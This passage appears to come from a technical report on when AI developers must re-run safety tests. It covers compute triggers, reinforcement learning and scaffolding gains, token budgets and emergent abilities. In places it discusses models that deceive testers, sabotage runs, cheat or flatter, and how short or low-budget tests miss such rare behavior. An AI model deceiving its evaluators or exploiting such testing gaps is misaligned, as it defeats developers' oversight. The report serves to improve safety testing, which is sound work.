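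These estimates include the benefit of longer thinking as well as better training. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to each, on a log scale. If the total gain is 10x, each accounts for about 3.2x, so a developer who tested the model without extended thinking would measure a gain below a 4x trigger. The division is rough because, even without extended thinking, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Epoch AI also had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training.

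### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A more capable model can use less raw training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. A trigger based on the ratio of GPT-5's raw compute to GPT-4.5's would then register a value below 1, meaning a decrease.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, with its thinking effort set to high, at 2.65. With the average Llama slope, this difference of 0.56 gives

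K = exp(0.56 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28

and the lowest and highest slopes give 106 and 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so GPT-5 was about a year's progress ahead. On the study's conversion to time horizons, it could complete tasks about eight times as long. Part of that advantage comes from GPT-5's longer thinking, so the K of 28 does not measure training alone.

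Epoch AI attributes the lower compute to a change in where OpenAI could get the best returns. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and much cheaper. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training spending at $2 million, and get the same overall performance.

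OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and training tasks that take time to design. Meanwhile, competitors were ahead at coding. Epoch AI analyst Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

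Much of this is inference from outside the company. The tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies by benchmark, and the dollar figures are only illustrative. The comparison also covers only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, the final-run figure would also leave out the compute used to train that model.

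The choice of A matters just as much here. Compared with o3, which scores 2.51, GPT-5 has a K of 2.3 with the average slope and 3.2 with the lowest. GPT-5 would therefore not have passed a 4x trigger if OpenAI had last run full tests on o3, but would have passed it several times over if the last full tests had been on GPT-4.5.

### What the scaling curves look like

The case for stating limits on pretraining as multiples was that a given multiple cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion at any scale. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this property, at least in the largest published study. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

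R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. This A and B are unrelated to models A and B.

With a starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, increasing compute fourfold from a quarter of C_mid raises the success rate from 28% to 40%. A fourfold increase from four times C_mid raises it from 52% to just under 58%. A rule that triggers tests after every 4x increase in reinforcement-learning compute would therefore allow very different amounts of change between tests, depending on where each increase began.

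Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted performance over the second 50,000. But they tested the model on held-out questions from the same collection as the training questions. Their work covers mathematics and some coding, so it can't be used to forecast a gain in biology or a change in honesty.

Reinforcement learning recipes differ in the highest score they can reach, which causes a problem for effective compute. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised this ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If A's recipe can never exceed 0.52 and B scores 0.55, no amount of reinforcement learning with A's recipe would match B, so K is undefined when measured in reinforcement learning compute. Converting the gain into pretraining compute avoids this problem, but only if more pretraining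 could plausibly have produced the gain.

Two studies add some detail but don't provide a general conversion. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute, and notes that few studies of this kind exist. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which uses chess, points out that pretraining laws take the model's later use as given, while reinforcement-learning laws take the starting model as given. A developer who changes both between A and B therefore can't simply combine the two kinds of law.

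Ord tries to compare reinforcement learning compute with pretraining compute, using OpenAI's published charts. Giving o1 100x more reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100x more compute when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. On this reading, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000x more of it. Ord combines this with other estimates to conclude that 1,000,000x more reinforcement learning has about the same effect as 100x more pretraining. At that rate, 10x more reinforcement learning would match only about 2.2x more pretraining.

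Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this is a lot to infer from a few points on charts with unnumbered horizontal axes. Better recipes can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000x to 100x. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit comes from letting models use longer outputs productively, but adds that reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks that its predecessor could not do with any amount of thinking time, which is the kind of change a safety test is meant to find.

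For a tenfold increase like the one from o1 to o3, Ord's rate gives 2.2x, while the claim that tripling post-training is at least as good as tripling pretraining implies 10x or more. Converting the difference between the two models' benchmark scores, 2.28 and 2.51, with the average slope gives 3.9x. None of these rates can replace a test on the models in question.

### Faster progress in some areas

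The shift to reinforcement learning is visible in industry-wide trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trend lines on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three: its general capabilities index, time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

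The fourth measure, from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed an acceleration.

All three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. It also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer thinking, because both arrived within a few months of each other. The finding gives developers good reason to distrust a K based on older trends, particularly for coding agents. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion or any propensity.

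### Four ways to close the gap

A developer could add reinforcement-learning FLOP to the total, convert test gains into an equivalent amount of pretraining, rely on a calendar clause, or test checkpoints (saved versions of the model) during the run. The step from o1 to o3 shows how much these four methods differ. The table uses Ord's illustrative compute shares, the Llama slopes, and the 4x and six-month limits from Anthropic's old policy.

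| Remedy | Result for o1 to o3 | New tests required? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the FLOP to the total | 1.09x | No |
| Convert test gains | 3.9x (3.2x to 6.8x) | Depends on the slope |
| Six-month clause | Four months between releases | No |
| Test checkpoints | Tests during the run | Yes |

**Adding the FLOP** is the easiest to audit, and it stops a developer from leaving a whole training stage out of the count. But it measures cost, and reinforcement learning has often been cheap for what it achieves. If it makes up a share s of total compute and the developer multiplies it by m, the total grows by

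1 + s × (m − 1)

For the total to increase 4x, reinforcement learning has to grow 301x if it starts at 1% of the total, 61x if it starts at 5%, and 7x if it starts at 50%. The rule is therefore least sensitive when reinforcement learning is new and improving quickly. It may be too sensitive later. For a model like Grok 4, with equal amounts of both kinds of training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total 5.5x, but at Ord's rate it would be worth only 2.2x more pretraining.

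**Converting test gains** measures the improvement itself, and must be done separately for each domain because an average can hide a jump in one of them. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index by 166 to 164 but trails it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A cautious developer would compare the largest domain K with the trigger. This still misses untested abilities. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, and it is hard to predict which benchmarks will benefit.

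A calendar clause needs no measurement and covers improvements that nobody thought to count, but a model can improve a lot before the period ends. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about 198 hours, so its whole jump on AIME took little more than a week. Anthropic informally estimated post-training gains at 3x a year, which is 1.7x in six months. If such gains now come two to three times as fast, six months are worth 3x to 5.2x.

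**Testing checkpoints** is the only one of the four that can catch a jump while it is happening. Tests should happen both on a fixed schedule and whenever the training setup changes. Tests at the halfway point of R1-Zero's run would have missed noticeable later changes. About four-fifths of the way through, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both performance and response length jumped. The model's style of reasoning also changed late. Early in training, it hardly ever used the word "wait" to reconsider its reasoning. It did so occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and far more after step 8,000.

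A full month-long round of tests can't fit inside an eight-day run, so checkpoint tests have to be short and mostly automatic. They are likely to miss rare behavior and anything a later training stage changes. If they measure only task success, they can also miss habits the model learns from flawed rewards. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 software frameworks for reinforcement learning. Thirteen had some mechanism for checking capability gains, but the survey reports no mechanism in any of them for auditing risks such as unsafe behavior. A developer who wants those checks during a run will probably have to build them, and should decide before the run starts which results would pause it.

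## Counting scaffolding, tools and thinking time added after testing

Tests during a training run can't cover improvements made after training ends. People can get better results from a finished model without changing its weights by writing better prompts, giving it a web browser, or building scaffolding that provides memory and a plan of work. They can also let it think for longer, run it many times and keep the best answer, or have one copy assign parts of a job to others. K stays at 1 by any measure of training, because none of these changes involves further training.

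Repeated attempts are the simplest case. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and an over 99% chance in a hundred. This only helps a user who can tell which attempt worked. The user can easily tell whether a program passes a test or breaks into a computer, but may not be able to tell whether a plan for a laboratory procedure would work.

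### Measuring enhancements in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced a measure of such improvements called compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have helped as much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues sorted what they call post-training enhancements into five types, and the table gives one example of each.

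| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer: calculator, search engine, calendar and others | Over 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Scaffolding | LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10x on a coding test | None | About 80x |
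| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 attempts | Over 26x on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Better fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned science and mathematics papers | About 5x on science, over 67x on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some more than 20x. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so it would barely raise the total even under a rule that counts every FLOP.

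Many of the gains are lower bounds because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and instead looked in published results for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. For example, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, paired with a model that rated its attempts, did better on school mathematics problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter version. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26x.

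Where the data allowed, they interpolated. On another mathematics test, about 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 percentage points, and a better way of training the rating model raised it by 8. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the better method was worth

200^(8 ÷ 20) ≈ 8

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the individual figures are rough. People who invent a technique tend to publish the benchmarks on which it does well. A large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. The estimate for step-by-step prompting was too high because it relied on a large model trained on too little data for its size, and newer models showed smaller gains. Some agents could do tasks that no plain model could do at all, so the compute-equivalent gain on those tasks has no meaningful value.

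Gains also varied between tasks. Toolformer's gain was over 20x on arithmetic but about 1x on translation, even though the model had a translation tool. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined enhancements are worth less than the product of their separate gains, but they had too little data to check.

These figures don't apply directly to a 2026 model, because developers now train models to reason step by step. A test of a current model therefore already includes much of the gain that prompt once added. Only the gain still available beyond the tested setup matters.

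### One good scaffold can exceed the limit

Let E be the compute-equivalent gain of everything added since A's tests. The change that a user could see is then

total K = (K from training) × E

If the weights stay the same, adding a scaffold worth 5x gives a total K of 5, which is above a 4x limit. If training gives a new version a K of 1.5, enhancements worth only 2.7x would put it over the limit. E has to be measured separately for each kind of task, since a calculator worth 20x on arithmetic may not help with other tasks.

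*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) measured how much scaffolds improve a model whose weights stay fixed. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 3,900 test items using scaffolds written by itself or by other AI models. On one platform, its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points with its own scaffolds and by 31 with scaffolds from stronger models. An outsider can therefore improve an old model's results by having a newer model write a scaffold for it. The old model's developer could not have tested that scaffold before the newer model existed.

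We can convert these gains into E using the slope assumed in the earlier mathematics example, where each doubling of pretraining compute adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer. A 31-point rise adds at least 1.28 to the log-odds, whatever the starting score, so E is at least 5.9x. For a 17-point rise, E is at least 2.6x. On that assumed slope, the stronger models' scaffolds would exceed a 4x limit, while the model's own might not.

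A test result therefore describes a model in a particular setup. A developer who wants to reuse the result should record:

- the weights and system prompt
- the tools and permissions
- the scaffold
- the token limit and number of attempts
- how the testers chose the final answer
- whether the model received feedback along the way

The last two are easy to overlook. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, repeated submission added 9 points without feedback and 25 when the models were told whether each answer was right.

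Measured rates of behavior depend on the setup too. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a forbidden action at each step of a job. Over 100 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is about 1%. A scaffold that keeps it working for 1,000 steps raises that to 9.5%, even though the chance at each step is the same. A new tool may also create opportunities for misbehavior that the original tests did not include.

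### How thinking time trades against training

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that a developer could make up for about ten times less training compute by using 10 to 100 times more compute at test time. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked this against recent benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

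Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The two token counts actually differ by a factor of about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders. Both are within the older range. If x is the number of orders of magnitude of tokens that replace one order of training compute, multiplying the token budget by m gives

E = m^(1/x)

| Exchange rate x | E from 10x more tokens | Extra tokens that match 4x training compute |
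|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10x | 4x |
| 1.2 | 6.8x | 5.3x |
| 1.4 | 5.2x | 7x |
| 2 | 3.2x | 16x |

At three of these four rates, a user who allows ten times as many tokens as the testers did exceeds a 4x limit. Many users could afford that many tokens for a single important task.

The exchange rate is only a rough guide, because Ruiloba Portilla compared groups of models that also differed in age and training method. It also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b. It gained about five times as much per extra token on a scientific coding benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on a customer-service benchmark.

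Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens eventually stopped raising scores in every release period, so the formula applies only while the score is still rising. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. The budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so a limit taken from last year's models may be too low for this year's.

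### Scores plotted against budget

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured this rise directly. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far larger token budgets than usual and recorded how many tokens each model had used when it first solved a task. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from its usual level, or the top of its usual range, to the study's level.

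| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

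The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of related work from July 2026, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly helped even though the usual budget was tiny. AISI thinks more compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

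Models varied widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also used a single simple scaffold and regard their results as a conservative lower bound. For example, splitting the same total budget among ten shorter attempts and counting the best one raised the average score on HealthBench from 0.50 to 0.78. Scores that look flat on one kind of chart can still rise a lot when the tokens are used another way.

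AISI's curve for hacking tasks is the clearest for a dangerous capability. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models had a time horizon of about 2 hours at an 80% success rate. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. On the rough conversion used earlier, where 4x effective compute makes the time horizon 2.4 times as long, going from 2 to 14 hours corresponds to about 22x effective compute. The exchange rates above give 4.5x to 20x for the same increase in tokens. The 22x is imprecise because the time-horizon conversion came from other models and mostly from other kinds of task, but all of these figures are above 4x.

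A low token budget can also make K look too small when comparing two models. Newer models generally make better use of extra tokens, and AISI found that the past year's growth in the time horizon for hacking was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles between A and B at the small budget, growth that is 60% steeper would triple it at the large one. The same rough conversion gives a K of 3.0 at the small budget and 5.8 at the large one, on opposite sides of a 4x limit. Giving A and B the same budget makes the comparison fair, but that budget must also be large enough to show what B can do.

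### Falling costs

Epoch AI argues that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. A developer might reasonably ignore a result that needs $50,000 worth of tokens because few people would pay for it, but at the faster rate the same result could cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took around 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months.

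*The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the factor at 13 a year across five benchmarks. Individual cases vary a lot. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a fall by a factor of about 750. At 13 times a year, the factor would have been less than 50.

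Suppose testers can spend $500 on each attempt, and a dangerous task would take $10,000 of computing. The cost would fall to $500 in 22 months if it dropped by a factor of 5 each year, or in 14 months if it dropped by a factor of 13.

Much of this fall comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer or cheaper tokens, so not all of it applies to a model that has already been tested. The cost of running fixed weights falls through better chips and more efficient software, usually more slowly. A developer relying on A's old results needs that slower rate. The faster rate matters for small new models, which may do cheaply what only A could do before. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the savings, since distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

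### Choosing a test budget

Testers should use the largest budget that a relevant user or attacker could plausibly afford, including one who would pay for a single success. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks for something close to this, with capability tests that use a model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also consider what outsiders could achieve by fine-tuning them. Even so, OpenAI treats any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

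Testers can set a starting token budget based on how long the feared task takes a person. AISI finds that an agent uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long tasks. No model finished AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a computer network with less than 30 million tokens, so a 2.5-million-token limit would have made every model look incapable of it. These figures come from hacking and software tasks, and the relationship may differ in biology or persuasion.

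Too large a budget wastes money. AISI notes that testers may end up paying for tokens that add nothing to the estimate, as the extra 14 million tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro nearly did. Plotting the score against the budget shows whether more tokens are worthwhile. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the end of the curve as

(score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when the result is below 1. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 62% with 10 million, the slope is 6.6, so the test stopped too early. All ten models that they tested on a set of short hacking tasks were still above this threshold at 50 million tokens.

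A flat curve also needs checking. The model may have reached a time limit or kept repeating the same wrong answer, and a better scaffold might fix either problem. If testers don't have the budget to reach the flat part, they should report the score as a minimum and treat the model as more capable than the score indicates. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs but still lists this as an open question.

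### Leaving headroom

Testing at a high budget covers what people can do with the model now. Headroom is an extra safety margin for better tools and methods that come later. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic counted an enhancement as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or a large custom setup. The headroom was meant to cover the months after testing, when someone might modify the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products or steal it. But Anthropic admitted that "estimating these future effects is very difficult".

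The earlier rule for the next training step, k ≤ d ÷ h, can include this headroom. If later enhancements are worth e, it becomes

k ≤ d ÷ (h × e)

If the model is a factor of 6 below the dangerous level (d) and effective compute grows 1.23x during the tests (h), the developer could train up to 4.9x further if no enhancements were coming. Anthropic once informally estimated post-training gains at 3x a year, and enhancements of that size (e = 3) would reduce the limit to 1.6x. Most of the 2023 enhancements achieved at least 5x on their own, and an e of 5 puts the limit below 1, which leaves no room for further training. Even that limit could be too high, because Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from an enhancement than smaller ones.

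A developer can estimate e roughly from its own older models. Suppose a model scored 30% on a set of tasks a year ago, and the same weights score 45% with today's best tools and scaffolds. At 0.5 log-odds per doubling, as before, that is an effective-compute gain of about 2.5x in a year. Repeating this for several models would show how much the gain varies, although a new method could still produce a larger gain than any of those measured.

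How long the headroom has to last depends on who controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for risky uses, limit access, or withdraw a feature, so it needs headroom only until it can respond. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, so the headroom has to cover every later improvement.

### When to test again

Headroom can be smaller if the developer commits in advance to test again when the setup changes. OpenAI says it will watch for better elicitation methods and reassess as needed, and it separately treats significant changes in how it deploys a model as a possible reason for new tests. "As needed" leaves a lot to judgment, so it is better to write down specific conditions. Reasonable ones would be:

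- The model gets a tool of a new kind, such as a web browser, a way to run code, or laboratory equipment.
- It gets a new permission, such as sending messages, spending money or changing live software without approval.
- Users can exceed the largest token budget, number of attempts or number of cooperating agents in the tests.
- The developer opens fine-tuning to customers or releases the weights.
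- A new scaffold or prompt raises the score on a small, fixed set of risk-related tasks by more than a chosen amount.

The last condition requires the developer to keep rerunning the old model with new scaffolds, perhaps monthly. If the next full tests assumed an e of 3, the trigger should be well below 3x, so that the developer has time to respond before the gain reaches 3x. At 0.5 log-odds per doubling, a 2x gain raises the model's success rate on a task from 30% to 41%. With 50 independent tasks, chance alone could produce a difference that large, so the developer would need several hundred tasks or repeated runs on the same ones.

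Developers should test a model's behavior as well as its capability when they give it new permissions. If a model could only draft emails during its tests, nobody has seen how often it would send one it shouldn't. The developer can measure this with simulated recipients before turning the permission on, using the scaffold that users will have and the longest runs they will be allowed.

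## Whether behavior changes steadily with compute

Counting scaffolds and thinking time gives a more complete K, but a small K limits the change in behavior only if behavior changes little when capability changes little (the behavior premise). People often defend this premise by saying that AI models change steadily as compute grows. "Steadily" can mean at least three things, and only one of them is enough to establish the premise.

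### Monotonic, smooth and bounded

Let r(C) be the rate of some behavior in a model trained with effective compute C, with everything else about the training unchanged.

- r is monotonic if it always moves in the same direction as C grows.
- r is smooth if it has no jumps, so a small enough increase in C always produces a small change in r.
- r is bounded, for a step of k, if no increase in C of up to k times changes r by more than ε.

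The table gives invented rates for three behaviors.

| Effective compute | Cheating | Flattery | Refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2x | 2.1% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| 4x | 31% | 25% | 1.7% |
| 8x | 32% | 57% | 2.4% |
| 16x | 32% | 84% | 1.9% |

Cheating increases monotonically with compute but jumps somewhere between 2x and 4x. Flattery increases monotonically and smoothly, with its odds quadrupling each time compute doubles, but it rises by 23 percentage points between 1x and 4x. Refusals go up and down but never change by more than 0.9 percentage points. With k at 4 and ε at one percentage point, only refusals meet the claim.

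If a behavior changes smoothly with compute, some step is small enough to keep the change within a given limit, but that step may be too small to be practical. To keep the change in flattery within one point, the developer could increase effective compute by 1.23x at the start of the table but by only 1.02x where the curve is steepest. If a behavior changes monotonically and the developer has tested models at 1x and 4x, the result for a 2x model must fall between those two results. Refusals don't change monotonically, and the 2x model is worse than both of its tested neighbors.

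### The case for regularity

Loss is the most regular quantity in the field. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that scaling curves for loss hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's published losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra as evidence that pretraining is still producing gains. OpenAI's series is weaker evidence of regularity than a true scaling curve, because the training recipe changed between models and the loss fell faster in 2026.

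Aggregate capability scores are fairly regular too, and the combined benchmark score discussed earlier predicts time horizons well. But averaging produces some of this regularity. If 40 tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at different amounts of compute, the average climbs in steps of 2.5 points and looks smooth. A developer worried about one behavior therefore can't infer much about it from the average.

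Aggregate capability scores also depend only partly on pretraining. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Newer models still scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their scores rose at 52% of the rate for the best open-weight models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models.

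### Sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues collected the main evidence against steady change. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern but improved at about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much compute. The threshold therefore depends on how the model is built and trained as well as on the task. Wei and colleagues expect better data to lower it.

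Most of these jumps are limited evidence about a 4x step, because the models compared differed in compute by more than that. The two largest GPT-3 models took 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a gap of 13x. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Google's PaLM rose well above chance between 3 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a gap of about 8x. An ability that appears between two such models could have grown gradually as compute increased. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is better evidence about a 4x step, since the next smaller model in that family used about half as much compute.

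Scale can also change the effect of post-training. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on written instructions hurt performance on new tasks for models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less, and helped only at around 10^23 FLOP. A later study found the benefit in smaller models of a different design, so that threshold isn't fixed either. Still, a developer who gives A and B identical post-training can't assume it will have the same effect on both.

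### The argument about metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a model's loss per token is ℓ, its chance of getting a token right is e^(−ℓ). A task that needs L correct tokens, with no partial credit, then has a success rate of roughly

(e^(−ℓ))^L = e^(−ℓL)

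if errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is only an approximation. The table applies this to ten-token answers, with an invented loss that halves every time compute grows fourfold.

| Compute | Loss per token | One token right | All ten right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 4x | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 16x | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |

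The last column shows the models making fewer and fewer mistakes, but someone who sees only the "all ten right" column might report a new ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also used the strict scoring with many more test questions, and found that even the small models scored above chance. The earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish a low success rate from zero. Rare misbehavior is hard to detect for the same reason. A model that sabotages one run in 10,000 has a 90% chance of showing no sabotage in 1,000 runs.

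"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two strict metrics, exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the paper instead scored the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The paper also created a jump by changing the metric for a network that reconstructs images. The network improves gradually with size, but seems to acquire the ability suddenly if researchers count only images whose error falls below a cutoff.

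Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they pointed out that the loss didn't explain why scores rose sharply or let anyone predict when they would. Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that language models can never have emergent abilities, and they could not query some of the models in question, including PaLM. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought their work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

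A more recent survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that others persist. One kind appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random seeds. The scores form two clusters, one for copies that acquired an ability and one for copies that didn't, but the average over many copies can still rise gradually.

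This matters a lot for comparing two models, because a developer usually trains only one copy of each. Suppose that 20% of training runs at A's scale produce a model that deceives its testers half of the time, and the rest produce a model that never does. At B's scale, with four times the compute, the share is 26%. The average rate of deception rises only from 10% to 13%, but there is about a one-in-five chance that A never deceives its testers and B does so half of the time.

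Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every case they studied, their result supports the view that behavior changes smoothly with compute, but it doesn't limit how large the change can be. In the table above, every value changes smoothly, yet the chance of a perfect ten-token answer rises about sevenfold over a single 4x increase in compute. Strict scoring is often the right choice in safety work, since an attack on a computer network usually fails if one essential step fails. Their work does offer a better way to forecast. A developer can measure the success rate of each step in small models, where the overall success rate would be too low to see, and calculate when the whole attack is likely to start working.

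### Older studies of propensities across model sizes

The evidence above concerns models' capabilities. The early studies of their behavioral tendencies found that some increased, some decreased, and some reversed direction.

TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), consists of 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" In one family of open models, the largest gave truthful answers 17 percentage points less often than a model about 60 times smaller, or an average of about 6 points less for each fourfold increase in size. The models were trained on largely the same text and had no post-training, so this comparison comes close to varying compute alone. Wei and colleagues report that on the same benchmark GPT-3 stayed at chance at every size, while DeepMind's Gopher stayed there until its largest model, which scored more than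 20 points above chance. Differences in prompting and scoring may explain some of the contrast, and Lin and colleagues had selected the questions to trip up GPT-3. Even so, nobody could have predicted one family's curve from another's.

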